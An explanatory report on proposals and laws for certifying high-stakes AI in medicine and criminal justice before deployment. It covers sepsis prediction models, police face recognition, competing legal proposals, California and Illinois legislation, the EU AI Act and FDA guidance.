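# Certifying High-Stakes AI in Medicine and Criminal Justice Before Deployment

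## What certification is and why it is proposed for medicine and criminal justice

Certification of an AI system is a written statement, by a body other than the maker and the buyer, that the system meets stated criteria. Many ordinary products carry such a statement. Some doctors, academics and officials now want software that helps to diagnose patients, identify suspects or advise judges to be certified before anyone relies on it. In MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the two doctors who chaired a British inquiry wrote that any technology in healthcare "has to prove its worth". PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), a response from UK academics, proposed requiring certified technology and advance permission from an independent regulator for high-risk uses in policing.

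### Standards, declarations, certificates and licences

Motorcycle helmets are a useful example for learning the vocabulary of certification, because a buyer cannot see whether a helmet works. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2015), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes "novelty" helmets that look much like protective ones but fail all or almost all of the safety tests. Among injured riders at a Baltimore trauma centre, 28 of the 50 wearing novelty helmets had head injuries, compared with 37 of the 194 wearing certified ones.

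A *standard* is a list of requirements. The standard for motorcycle helmets on American roads is a federal rule with three performance tests, which *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures* (Bendig and Wietholter, 2026) describes as largely unchanged since 1973. A laboratory puts the helmet on a dummy head and drops it on an anvil, drops a metal striker onto it, and pulls on the chin strap. A standard sets requirements but does not show that any particular helmet meets them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a firm that calls itself "certified by ISO" holds a certificate from another body.

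Under the American rule, the maker decides that its own helmet passes and applies the label. US law calls this certifying, while ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), calls it a *declaration*. The distinction matters because nobody outside the company has to check anything before sale. The government runs spot tests afterwards. Ultimate Motorcycling's *Helmet Testing Failure Rate Revisited* (2023) added up the results since 2014 and found that 118 of 269 helmets had failed on performance. That is a poor record for a label that riders trust, even though the tally comes from an enthusiast magazine and the share on the shelves would be lower if the agency picks models it already suspects.

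*Certification* needs a third party. The Snell Foundation, a non-profit, certifies helmets that makers submit voluntarily. Under the procedure in its *Snell Helmet Certification Program*, the maker sends samples, Snell's technicians test them, and a single failure is cause for rejection. Snell then keeps buying certified helmets from shops and testing them. If one fails, it tests three more, and if another fails, the maker must stop producing the model as a certified product. Any structural change to the design also voids the certificate, a rule that is easy to apply to a helmet shell but much harder to apply to software that its maker keeps updating.

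Laboratories and certification bodies also have to be checked. *Accreditation* is a statement that such a body is competent and impartial. The Snell Foundation, for example, has held accreditation for its California laboratory since 1997. Some US health schemes use the word differently. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a company that received "accreditation" from URAC, a health-care accreditor, for the way it governs its AI. In the international vocabulary, that would be certification of an organisation.

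In an *audit*, someone gathers evidence and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. An audit may produce only a report, whereas a certificate requires a decision that the product passed. A *licence* is legal permission. Certification becomes licensing when the law forbids release without it, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

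The third-party condition is strict under ISO/IEC's definitions. A consultant who works for the maker and under its control is a first party. A hospital that tests a model it means to buy is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result, and so is a police force that evaluates its own cameras. ISO/IEC also lists regulators who protect consumers as second parties. Writers on AI usually apply the condition more loosely. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) counts a government agency as a possible certifier, so a drug or device regulator would qualify.

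### The systems at issue

The medical tools with the longest track record analyse images, marking a suspected bleed or tumour on a scan for a radiologist to look at. Early-warning tools monitor a patient's record for signs of decline. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one from Epic Systems, a US vendor of hospital records software. Every 15 minutes, the tool scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100.

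Language-model assistants are newer. They summarise records, suggest diagnoses to clinicians or answer patients directly. Their output is free text on almost any subject, so it can't be marked against a fixed answer key. Certifiers have nevertheless begun to offer schemes for them. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI, the British standards body, launched schemes in October 2026 that cover language-model performance and high-risk biometrics.

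In criminal justice, pretrial and sentencing risk scores use facts such as age and past convictions to give the judge an estimate of the chance that a person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Face recognition compares a face on camera with a list of stored images and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. DNA-mixture software analyzes crime-scene samples that contain several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the laboratory's readings would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had.

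Mistakes are much easier to discover with some of these tools than with others. A biopsy can settle what a scan showed. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant has no chance to skip court, so nobody learns whether the score was right. Investigators do not know who contributed to a DNA mixture from a real crime, so testers have to prepare mixtures from known donors instead.

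### Why buyers and affected people cannot judge for themselves

NHTSA attributed part of the trade in novelty helmets to "asymmetric information", meaning that the seller knows things the rider does not. Riders at least choose their own helmets, whereas patients and defendants have no say in which clinical or court software is used on them. A hospital, police force or court chooses the software, the vendor holds the evidence about it, and the patient or defendant bears the consequences of an error.

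Cihon and colleagues borrow two terms from management research for attributes that outsiders cannot see. A *credence* attribute, such as bias, becomes apparent only over many observations, so no single diagnosis or risk score reveals it. A *Potemkin* attribute stays hidden however long an outsider watches. The most important example here is how thoroughly the maker tested the system before release. A certifier can collect enough cases to measure credence attributes and demand inside access to establish Potemkin ones. An individual patient can do neither, and most hospitals would struggle to do either.

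Epic's sepsis model shows how far a developer's reported performance can exceed what outside studies find. The company released the first version in 2018, with a proprietary formula, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, and random guessing gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

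Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but nobody had yet reported an outside test across several health systems. Wong and colleagues studied it in four health systems and found accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92. The vendor's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, for which the study had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting. Those figures were about right, but the vendor's figure for the first version had been well off. A hospital that bought either version early had no good way of knowing whether the vendor's figures were accurate. Certification is meant to remove that uncertainty, more than to remove any particular bad model.

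Professional assessors face this problem too. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists access to information as one of the main barriers for firms that examine AI systems, because companies under audit may withhold material as commercially confidential.

Police forces that buy AI systems often also produce the evidence on how well those systems work. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported that London's Metropolitan Police had announced "just one false alert" from almost half a million faces scanned in a pilot in Croydon, but had not released the full evaluation. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, complained in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework".

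A certificate helps only if it is accurate and its criteria are the right ones. Cihon and colleagues warn that some schemes certify products that do not meet the criteria, while others enforce their criteria faithfully but change nothing that matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives a possible example of the second problem: New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of hiring software seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

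CDEI, a UK government unit, interviewed experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of oversight to mature, because it needs agreed standards to certify against. Two years later the government's roadmap still described AI standards as developing. NTIA records a different worry, that compulsory certification would favour large established companies, which can afford the process. The shortage of standards looks like the harder obstacle, because public money could cover a small firm's fees, but examiners cannot certify a system until the requirements have been written.

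### What each field already has

Regulators have reviewed medical devices before sale for decades, including devices that use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995, and Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology accounts for more than three quarters of recent authorisations. About 96% of the total came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is outside review, but it requires less evidence than a clinical trial showing that patients do better.

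The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for medicine, in claiming that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. The claim is closer to the truth for most criminal justice tools. A court may examine a tool when a defendant challenges it, but only in that case and after the authorities have begun using the tool. Emily Keaney of the UK's data protection regulator said in August 2026 that a growing number of police forces were introducing live face recognition with no experience of using it in public places. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes her warning that a false match can lead to wrongful accusation or arrest.

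### Three measures of accuracy

Arguments about any of these systems depend on a few simple ratios that people regularly confuse. Of every 1,000 patients like those at Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, about 64 develop sepsis. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases, and at that setting it correctly raised no alert for 88% of the other patients.

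| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 38 | 112 | 150 |
| Model stays silent | 26 | 824 | 850 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags: 38 of 64, or about 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without it whom the system wrongly flags: 112 of 936, or 12%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 38 of 150, or about 25% (the researchers' figure, from unrounded data, is 26%). About three in four alerts from this model are therefore for patients who don't have sepsis.

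Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, were used at a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, it would flag 6 of them along with 119 patients who do not, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 5%. A figure measured at one hospital can therefore mislead a buyer at another.

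Police accuracy figures need the same care. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live face recognition alerts in 2024–25 were true, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. Few alerts, then, could have led an officer to stop the wrong person. The figure doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody counted the wanted people who passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

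A body certifying such systems would face decisions in roughly this order. It would choose a form of certificate and decide which systems and uses need one. It would then need tests of safety and fairness. Each field would have to decide who runs the scheme, since hospitals and courts answer to different authorities, and who keeps the certifier independent and competent. The certifier would next need legal or technical ways to examine commercial models without revealing their makers' secrets. After issuing a certificate, it would have to decide how long the certificate remains valid as the software, patients and policing change.

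## Forms of certification that have been proposed

The designers of a certification scheme must decide early what happens to a system without a certificate. The law could keep it off the market, as it does an unapproved drug, or allow its sale but make the maker easier to sue. Under the mildest option, the maker would lose only the customers who look for a certificate. Legal scholars have developed detailed proposals for each of these options. Several US states have been legislating on a different idea, in which the government licenses private organisations to check the systems.

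### Approval before sale

The strictest proposal treats algorithms like medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, argued that the law should forbid the sale of certain algorithms until a new federal agency had approved them. The maker would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and adequately safeguarded against harmful misuse. Tutt expected machine-learning systems to resemble drugs. A drug company often can't predict a compound's side effects or fully explain why it works, but a trial can show whether patients get better. He also expected lawsuits to come too late, because an algorithm may do small harms over a long time or a grave harm very rarely, and a victim would struggle to trace either to anyone's mistake.

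Tutt's proposed agency would not review most algorithms. He sketched a scale that runs from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, through Type 2, whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, up to systems that match human intelligence or improve themselves. The scale fits criminal justice badly, because a pretrial score that adds up points for age and past convictions is Type 0, yet it can help to put someone in jail. The agency would also consider how dangerous an algorithm was, and for court software it would have to rely almost entirely on that criterion.

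The agency would write several kinds of standard. Design standards would cover matters such as how explainable an algorithm's outputs are, and liability standards would divide the blame for harm among programmers, distributors and users. Performance standards would set numerical thresholds, such as Tutt's example for a self-driving car of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, shown with 95% confidence.

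This test is much harder to pass than it looks. Suppose a car's true rate were exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per hundred million miles, and accidents were independent. Its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be e^(−1.13*m*), which falls to 5% only when *m* reaches about 2.65. The maker would therefore need about 265 million miles without a death to meet the standard, and more if there were any. A sepsis model can be tested this way with far less data, because a few thousand hospital records may contain hundreds of cases. Rare and serious errors, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, require far more.

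Tutt also wanted the agency to control disclosure, using a scale from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Disclosures can be cursory or thorough, go to a few outside experts or to everyone, and come immediately or years later. A light requirement would have an outside organisation certify the code or training data without revealing it. A moderate one would make the company describe how well the algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make. Under a strict one, the agency would order the company to publish technical details, overriding trade-secret law if necessary. Private certification is one of the mild tools in this scheme, where the severe one is the agency's approval.

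The agency and the applicant would agree on which studies could prove that the algorithm met the standard for approval. The agency could attach conditions, such as approving a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and anyone who used it elsewhere would face legal penalties. Tutt wanted one agency for all fields because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators might treat it differently. That argument now looks weak in medicine, where the FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices and judging software that reads scans takes knowledge of radiology as well as of algorithms. Criminal justice has no comparable regulator for a single agency to replace.

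### Certification rewarded in liability law

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) outlines a statute for an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. The courts would provide the incentive to seek a certificate.

If an uncertified diagnostic tool harmed a patient, the companies that built it, supplied a component and sold it would all face *strict liability*, so the patient would have to prove that the tool caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so the patient could collect the full damages from any one of the companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself. If the tool were certified, the patient would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. A public fund would pay successful claimants when every responsible company was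 insolvent. Whenever someone won a negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report, much as investigators do after a plane crash.

Developers would run the safety tests themselves and send in the results, so the agency would review evidence more than produce it. Scherer also included a grandfather clause that would normally exempt systems already in commercial operation twelve months before enactment. If Congress passed such a statute today, the clause would cover Epic's rebuilt sepsis model and a great many other tools now in hospitals. The agency could, however, set up a separate review for existing systems that seemed risky.

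Scherer did not give the agency the power to ban because he thought it would stifle innovation. He also doubted that any regulator could foresee much about a young technology. The few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and experts on current systems may misjudge later ones. He trusted courts even less with general questions of safety, because a court sees a technology only after it has hurt someone and hears about it from experts whom the two sides have hired. He left courts to decide who was responsible for a particular injury, which they do well.

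This design depends on somebody suing, which makes it more promising for medicine than for criminal justice. A patient with a missed tumour can use the biopsy as evidence, but a defendant whom a judge detained after a high risk score has no comparable proof that the score was wrong. Scherer observes that plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, so a company selling risk scores to courts could probably skip certification and lose little.

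### Licensed private certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete on price and method, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark hoped that private regulators would invent better tests than a ministry could. The danger is that regulators would compete by being lenient to the companies that pay them.

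American legislators have taken up a version of this under the name *independent verification organisation*. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the successive versions of California's bill. Originally, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, and a developer whose model was certified by one of them could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next version weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, and later drafts dropped the presumption. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

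The scope of the audit also narrowed. One draft defined the audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted text refers to the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A hospital would learn much less from this second kind of audit about whether a sepsis model works.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Developers do not have to hire a verification organisation, and the state has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the framework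 as a first step towards more compulsory audits.

Several California bills lost an audit requirement on their way through the legislature, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing in July. One of the bills concerned biased AI in health care. An early version required independent audits, but the version pending in July called only for developers and health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify biased systems.

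Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois has become the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the act concerns "catastrophic risks" from the most advanced models, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored California's bill, announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of verification organisations. It also reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

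A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license the verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to engage one twice a year. Neither that draft nor the Illinois law is aimed at the makers of sepsis models or pretrial scores. California's definition of AI is broad enough to include these tools, but their makers do not have to take part in the state's scheme.

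### A voluntary label for police technology

The most detailed plan for criminal justice is designed to work without legislation. *Policing Police Tech* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2022) describes how an independent body might certify products that police forces buy. The lawyers who wrote it, from New York University's Policing Project, spoke to more than 50 people, drawn equally from civil society, government and industry. They conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

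One worked example is the automated licence-plate reader, a camera that alerts police when a wanted car passes. It also stores the time and place of every plate it reads, so police can later reconstruct where a driver has been. The longer a force keeps the data, the more of someone's movements it can trace. If one product keeps data for 28 days and another for 120, a pass/fail scheme with a 30-day limit would certify only the first. A descriptive scheme would certify both and state the number of days on each label. A graded scheme would give the 28-day product the better mark.

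Many of the people consulted disliked pass/fail certification. A laboratory can test how long a product keeps data, but no test can establish that 30 days of tracking is acceptable and 31 is too much. Towns may reasonably disagree about the limit, and some of those consulted doubted that anyone could agree on a common standard for privacy or racial justice. They were far more supportive of providing reliable information about products. Police officers described relying on something close to rumour between forces to learn which products were good.

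One drawback of a descriptive label is that a town council must know how to interpret a figure like "120 days". One person suggested copying food labels, which print the amount of salt beside the recommended daily allowance. Another proposed marking only the worst products, with a stamp of disapproval. There is some evidence that publishing facts alone can influence vendors. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes accuracy rankings for face recognition without approving any product, and Friedman and colleagues note that companies often advertise their positions in them.

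#### What "it works" would mean

Friedman and colleagues distinguish three levels of efficacy. A certifier could check that a license plate reader reads plates correctly, that it helps police solve cases, or that it makes the public safer. Police and campaigners both wanted the first check, since even that information is hard to get. But many experts thought accuracy results were worthless unless they showed something about the tool's value in real police work.

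Each higher level of certification requires something harder to measure. Even the basic check needs expensive test sets, and vendors can dispute the results. To show that a reader helps solve crimes, the certifier would need records that many police forces don't keep, and would have to rule out other causes of any change in the number of crimes solved. Improved public safety is harder still to show, because people have to agree on whether to count closed cases, deterred crimes, or residents' survey answers. Medicine has similar levels, from reading a scan correctly to helping the doctor to making patients healthier, but it also has an established way to test them, the clinical trial.

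Friedman and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative: regulating the vendor's claims. A company that wanted the label would have to either advertise only results vetted by independent researchers or publish the data behind the results it advertised. This seems the most practical of their suggestions. It would have applied directly to Epic's accuracy figures for its first sepsis model.

#### Certifying a product or a use

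Certifying a product without certifying its uses may not be enough, as a case in Baltimore shows. The city announced a network of street cameras in 2005 and held public hearings to reassure residents. In 2016, journalists revealed that police had also been filming the city from planes for up to ten hours a day. The department said the flights merely extended the existing camera programme. Under a scheme that certified uses, the cameras could have been certified for watching streets but not for work with aircraft.

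The simplest option is to certify a product without considering how it will be used. Friedman and colleagues compare this to kosher certification, since a kosher cheese can still end up on a bacon cheeseburger. Such a scheme is easy to run and would spare each police force from testing products itself. But police can use the same licence plate reader to look for the cars of violent suspects or to help collect fines, which fall most heavily on mainly minority neighbourhoods. Many of the experts doubted that a label that ignored this difference was worth having.

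A certifier could influence how a product is used by setting requirements for its design. It might require that a license plate reader automatically delete data after seven days, or that a drone's flight paths appear on a public website. Some limits are difficult to build in. If police may search old plate data only for serious crimes, the software can prompt the officer for a reason and record the answer, but it can't verify that the answer is true.

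The certifier could also certify particular uses, such as alerts about people wanted for felonies but not the pursuit of minor offences. It could publish those limits and leave local politicians to enforce them, or enforce them itself by certifying a product only for forces with proper rules and training. Friedman and colleagues expect enforcement by the certifier to work better but cost a great deal. Milder variants include printing warnings about uncertified uses, as on a drug label, or certifying the officers who operate the tool.

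How much a voluntary certifier can demand depends on its standing. If most police forces insisted on the label, vendors would have to accept a public website that nobody could switch off. If a new certifier demanded the same, vendors might go without the label. Some police representatives said that the prospect of less public anger might not be enough to change what forces buy.

The consultation also exposed a contradiction in the plan, which was attractive because nobody had to wait for legislators. The people consulted broadly agreed that a public body should do the certifying, because they did not trust one that depended on industry funding. But setting up a public body with real powers takes political support. A House of Lords committee that recommended certification for British policing in the same year addressed its proposal to the government from the start.

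### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | What is compulsory | What a refusal costs the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | A federal agency | Approval before sale, for selected algorithms | The right to sell the product |
| Scherer | A government agency, using the developer's test results | Nothing | Strict, joint and several liability for harm |
| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators with a government licence | Buying oversight from one of them | It must satisfy another licensed regulator or stay out of the market |
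| Friedman and colleagues | An independent certifier, public or non-profit | Nothing, unless buyers or funders insist | Sales to buyers who want the label |

California's law was originally similar to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, with some of Scherer's liability reward added, but its final version is closer to the form in the bottom row of the table. A developer that ignores the law gives up some evidence it might have used in court and may lose a few customers.

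### Objections to a gate, and the replies

Delay is the most familiar complaint about approval before sale. Scherer notes that a US federal agency has to analyse a proposed rule, clear it with a White House office and invite public comment, by which time the product may have hurt someone or become obsolete. Tutt replies with the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed an antibacterial drug with a poison used in antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and Congress introduced review before sale the following year. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, the FDA held the application for a year because the evidence did not support the claims, and during that year the drug was found to harm unborn children. Thousands of children worldwide were born with severe disabilities, but only a handful in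 the United States, where the company had given out experimental doses.

These cases show that delay can save lives, but not that it does so on balance, because Tutt counts the victims of drugs that nobody had reviewed and leaves out the patients who died waiting for good ones. With AI, the balance will differ from product to product. Patients would probably have lost little if a regulator had held back Epic's first sepsis model until outsiders had tested it. They could lose more from a delay to a scan reader that finds bleeds tired radiologists miss.

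A related worry is expense, and Friedman and colleagues point out that a dominant company may want a strict standard for this reason. A large maker of plate readers might favour a rule that every product must analyse racial disparities in its own use, knowing that smaller rivals can't afford to build the feature. The best reply is that tests run by buyers cost money too. The United States has more than 18,000 police agencies, and a small vendor might well prefer one demanding examination to hundreds of separate ones.

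Business groups in California have argued that AI auditing is too immature to rely on. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors had neither standard procedures nor rules of conduct. Anthropic responded to the same shortage differently in 2024, arguing for a prototype testing regime as the way to find out what works. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the authorities to block the release of advanced models that failed safety tests, just as they ground unsafe aircraft.

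Amodei was writing about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so his change of mind has little bearing on court software. The objection is strong for some of the systems in this report and weak for others. Researchers know how to measure whether a model detects sepsis, but they have no agreed test for an assistant that answers any medical question a patient might type. Where tests are poor, a descriptive certificate can at least report what the examiner found, while a pass/fail certificate makes the result seem more reliable than it is.

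A label may also give legislators an excuse to do nothing. When American politicians threatened to restrict violent video games, the industry introduced age ratings and the threat receded. Friedman and colleagues answer that the ratings may have worked, and that legislators were neglecting police technology anyway. They want the certifier to help bring about legislation by lobbying and by collecting facts, such as how often police search license plate data more than thirty days old. The evidence from California is inconclusive. Its voluntary scheme arrived after proposals for compulsory audits had repeatedly failed, so it is hard to say that the scheme displaced them, but companies can now cite it against new proposals.

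Some critics object to certifying surveillance tools. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, argues that regulation based on managing risk tends to improve a technology when the proper question may be whether anyone should use it. Certifying face recognition as accurate and unbiased would make it easier to buy, but would not address the complaint that police should not be scanning crowds. Friedman and colleagues reply that police already use these tools and that fewer than two dozen American jurisdictions had banned face recognition by 2022. They add that a certifier could decline to examine the most harmful products. Their reply is a fair judgement of what was politically possible, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle. A town still deciding whether to allow face recognition has good reason to settle that question before considering certification.

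Several of the people Friedman and colleagues consulted feared that a court would give extra weight to an arrest because the tool behind it was certified. A certificate shows how a system performed across many cases under test conditions, not whether the match in one blurred image is correct. Those consulted wanted any pass/fail certificate to carry an explicit warning about its weight in criminal trials, similar in spirit to California's wording for civil lawsuits. A warning may have little effect once a jury has heard the word "certified". Publishing the test results and their limits would probably help more, because a defence lawyer could then show that the police had used the tool outside its test conditions.

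Many of these objections are to strict requirements before deployment, and they have led to interest in looser requirements followed by closer supervision. The main argument for this approach comes from Scherer, who concedes that public use may be the only way to learn which kinds of AI are harmful. Tutt's conditional approval, which restricts a system to stated uses, could be extended so that an agency might allow a system in a few settings on modest evidence, then widen or withdraw permission as results came in. Friedman and colleagues add tools that would suit policing, including tip lines for the public, regular checks of search logs, and contracts that let a police force reclaim its money if a vendor breaks the rules. They think even recertifying systems every year or two would be a large improvement.

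This kind of supervision works only if mistakes come to light and someone has the power to act on them. Outside researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model only after hospitals had adopted it, and they had no authority to withdraw it. A medical regulator could fix that by requiring hospitals to report results, since patients' diagnoses usually become clear in time. A court can't do the same for the people it detains, because nobody can check whether their scores were right. The case for light review before deployment is therefore much stronger for a sepsis alert than for a pretrial risk score, even though medicine already requires such review and criminal justice does not.

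## Deciding which systems and uses need a certificate

Any compulsory scheme has to define which software needs a certificate, and companies read that definition closely because a product just outside it is much cheaper to sell. Tutt's scale sorted algorithms partly by their complexity, but the European Union and the United States start from the *intended use*, meaning the purpose, users, population and setting the maker specifies for the system. This approach usually covers the right products, but it also gives makers some control over whether their products need a certificate.

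### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*. The *provider*, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, show that it is accurate enough and allow for human oversight. Before sale, the system must pass a *conformity assessment*, which shows that it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, the provider does the assessment itself or goes to a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.

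A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The law firm summary *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, from William Fry, sets out the first, a list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Police face recognition and software that helps a judge apply the law are on this list. The second way relies on older product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that already needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software qualifies this way, because EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

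A provider whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk classification by concluding that the system poses no significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities may ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it beforehand, so the company that gains most from the exemption decides whether it applies. However, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to predict something like their future behaviour.

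High-risk status does not guarantee an outside check either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most cases providers may assess their own systems. Among the listed uses, an outside body can be required only for biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or read their emotions. Even the providers of these systems may assess them themselves once they can follow *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards that the Commission has formally recognised. A hospital therefore gets something much closer to a certificate for its scan-reading software than a court gets for its risk-scoring system, which comes with a declaration from its maker.

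### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them in July. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators said that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. That is a fair reason, but the delay lets police forces and courts keep buying listed systems without any assessment under the Act.

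Older systems may have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This resembles the grandfather clause in Scherer's proposal, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline would apply to a risk score that courts already use.

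Medical devices stayed under the AI Act, and only machinery moved to a separate regime. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the overlap between the Act and device law as a central issue in the negotiations in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The association got the delay it had asked for, but its members still face both sets of rules. To limit duplication, a maker follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Notified bodies for devices can do this under their existing designation if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

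The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching AI Act duties. Until it does, nobody can say how much the Act will add to what device makers already have to prove.

The omnibus also narrowed the term *safety component*. A feature that only adds convenience or speeds up a service, such as software that tidies a scanner's menus, no longer counts as one. But a feature whose failure would endanger health or safety does count, whatever purpose the maker states.

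### The American boundary

The FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device, which broadly means that its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress removed some *clinical decision support*, software that advises clinicians, from that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the four conditions for exclusion:

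1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms or a single test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients is a device.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

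For example, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition, because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, especially when they are in a hurry. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alert, as Epic's model does.

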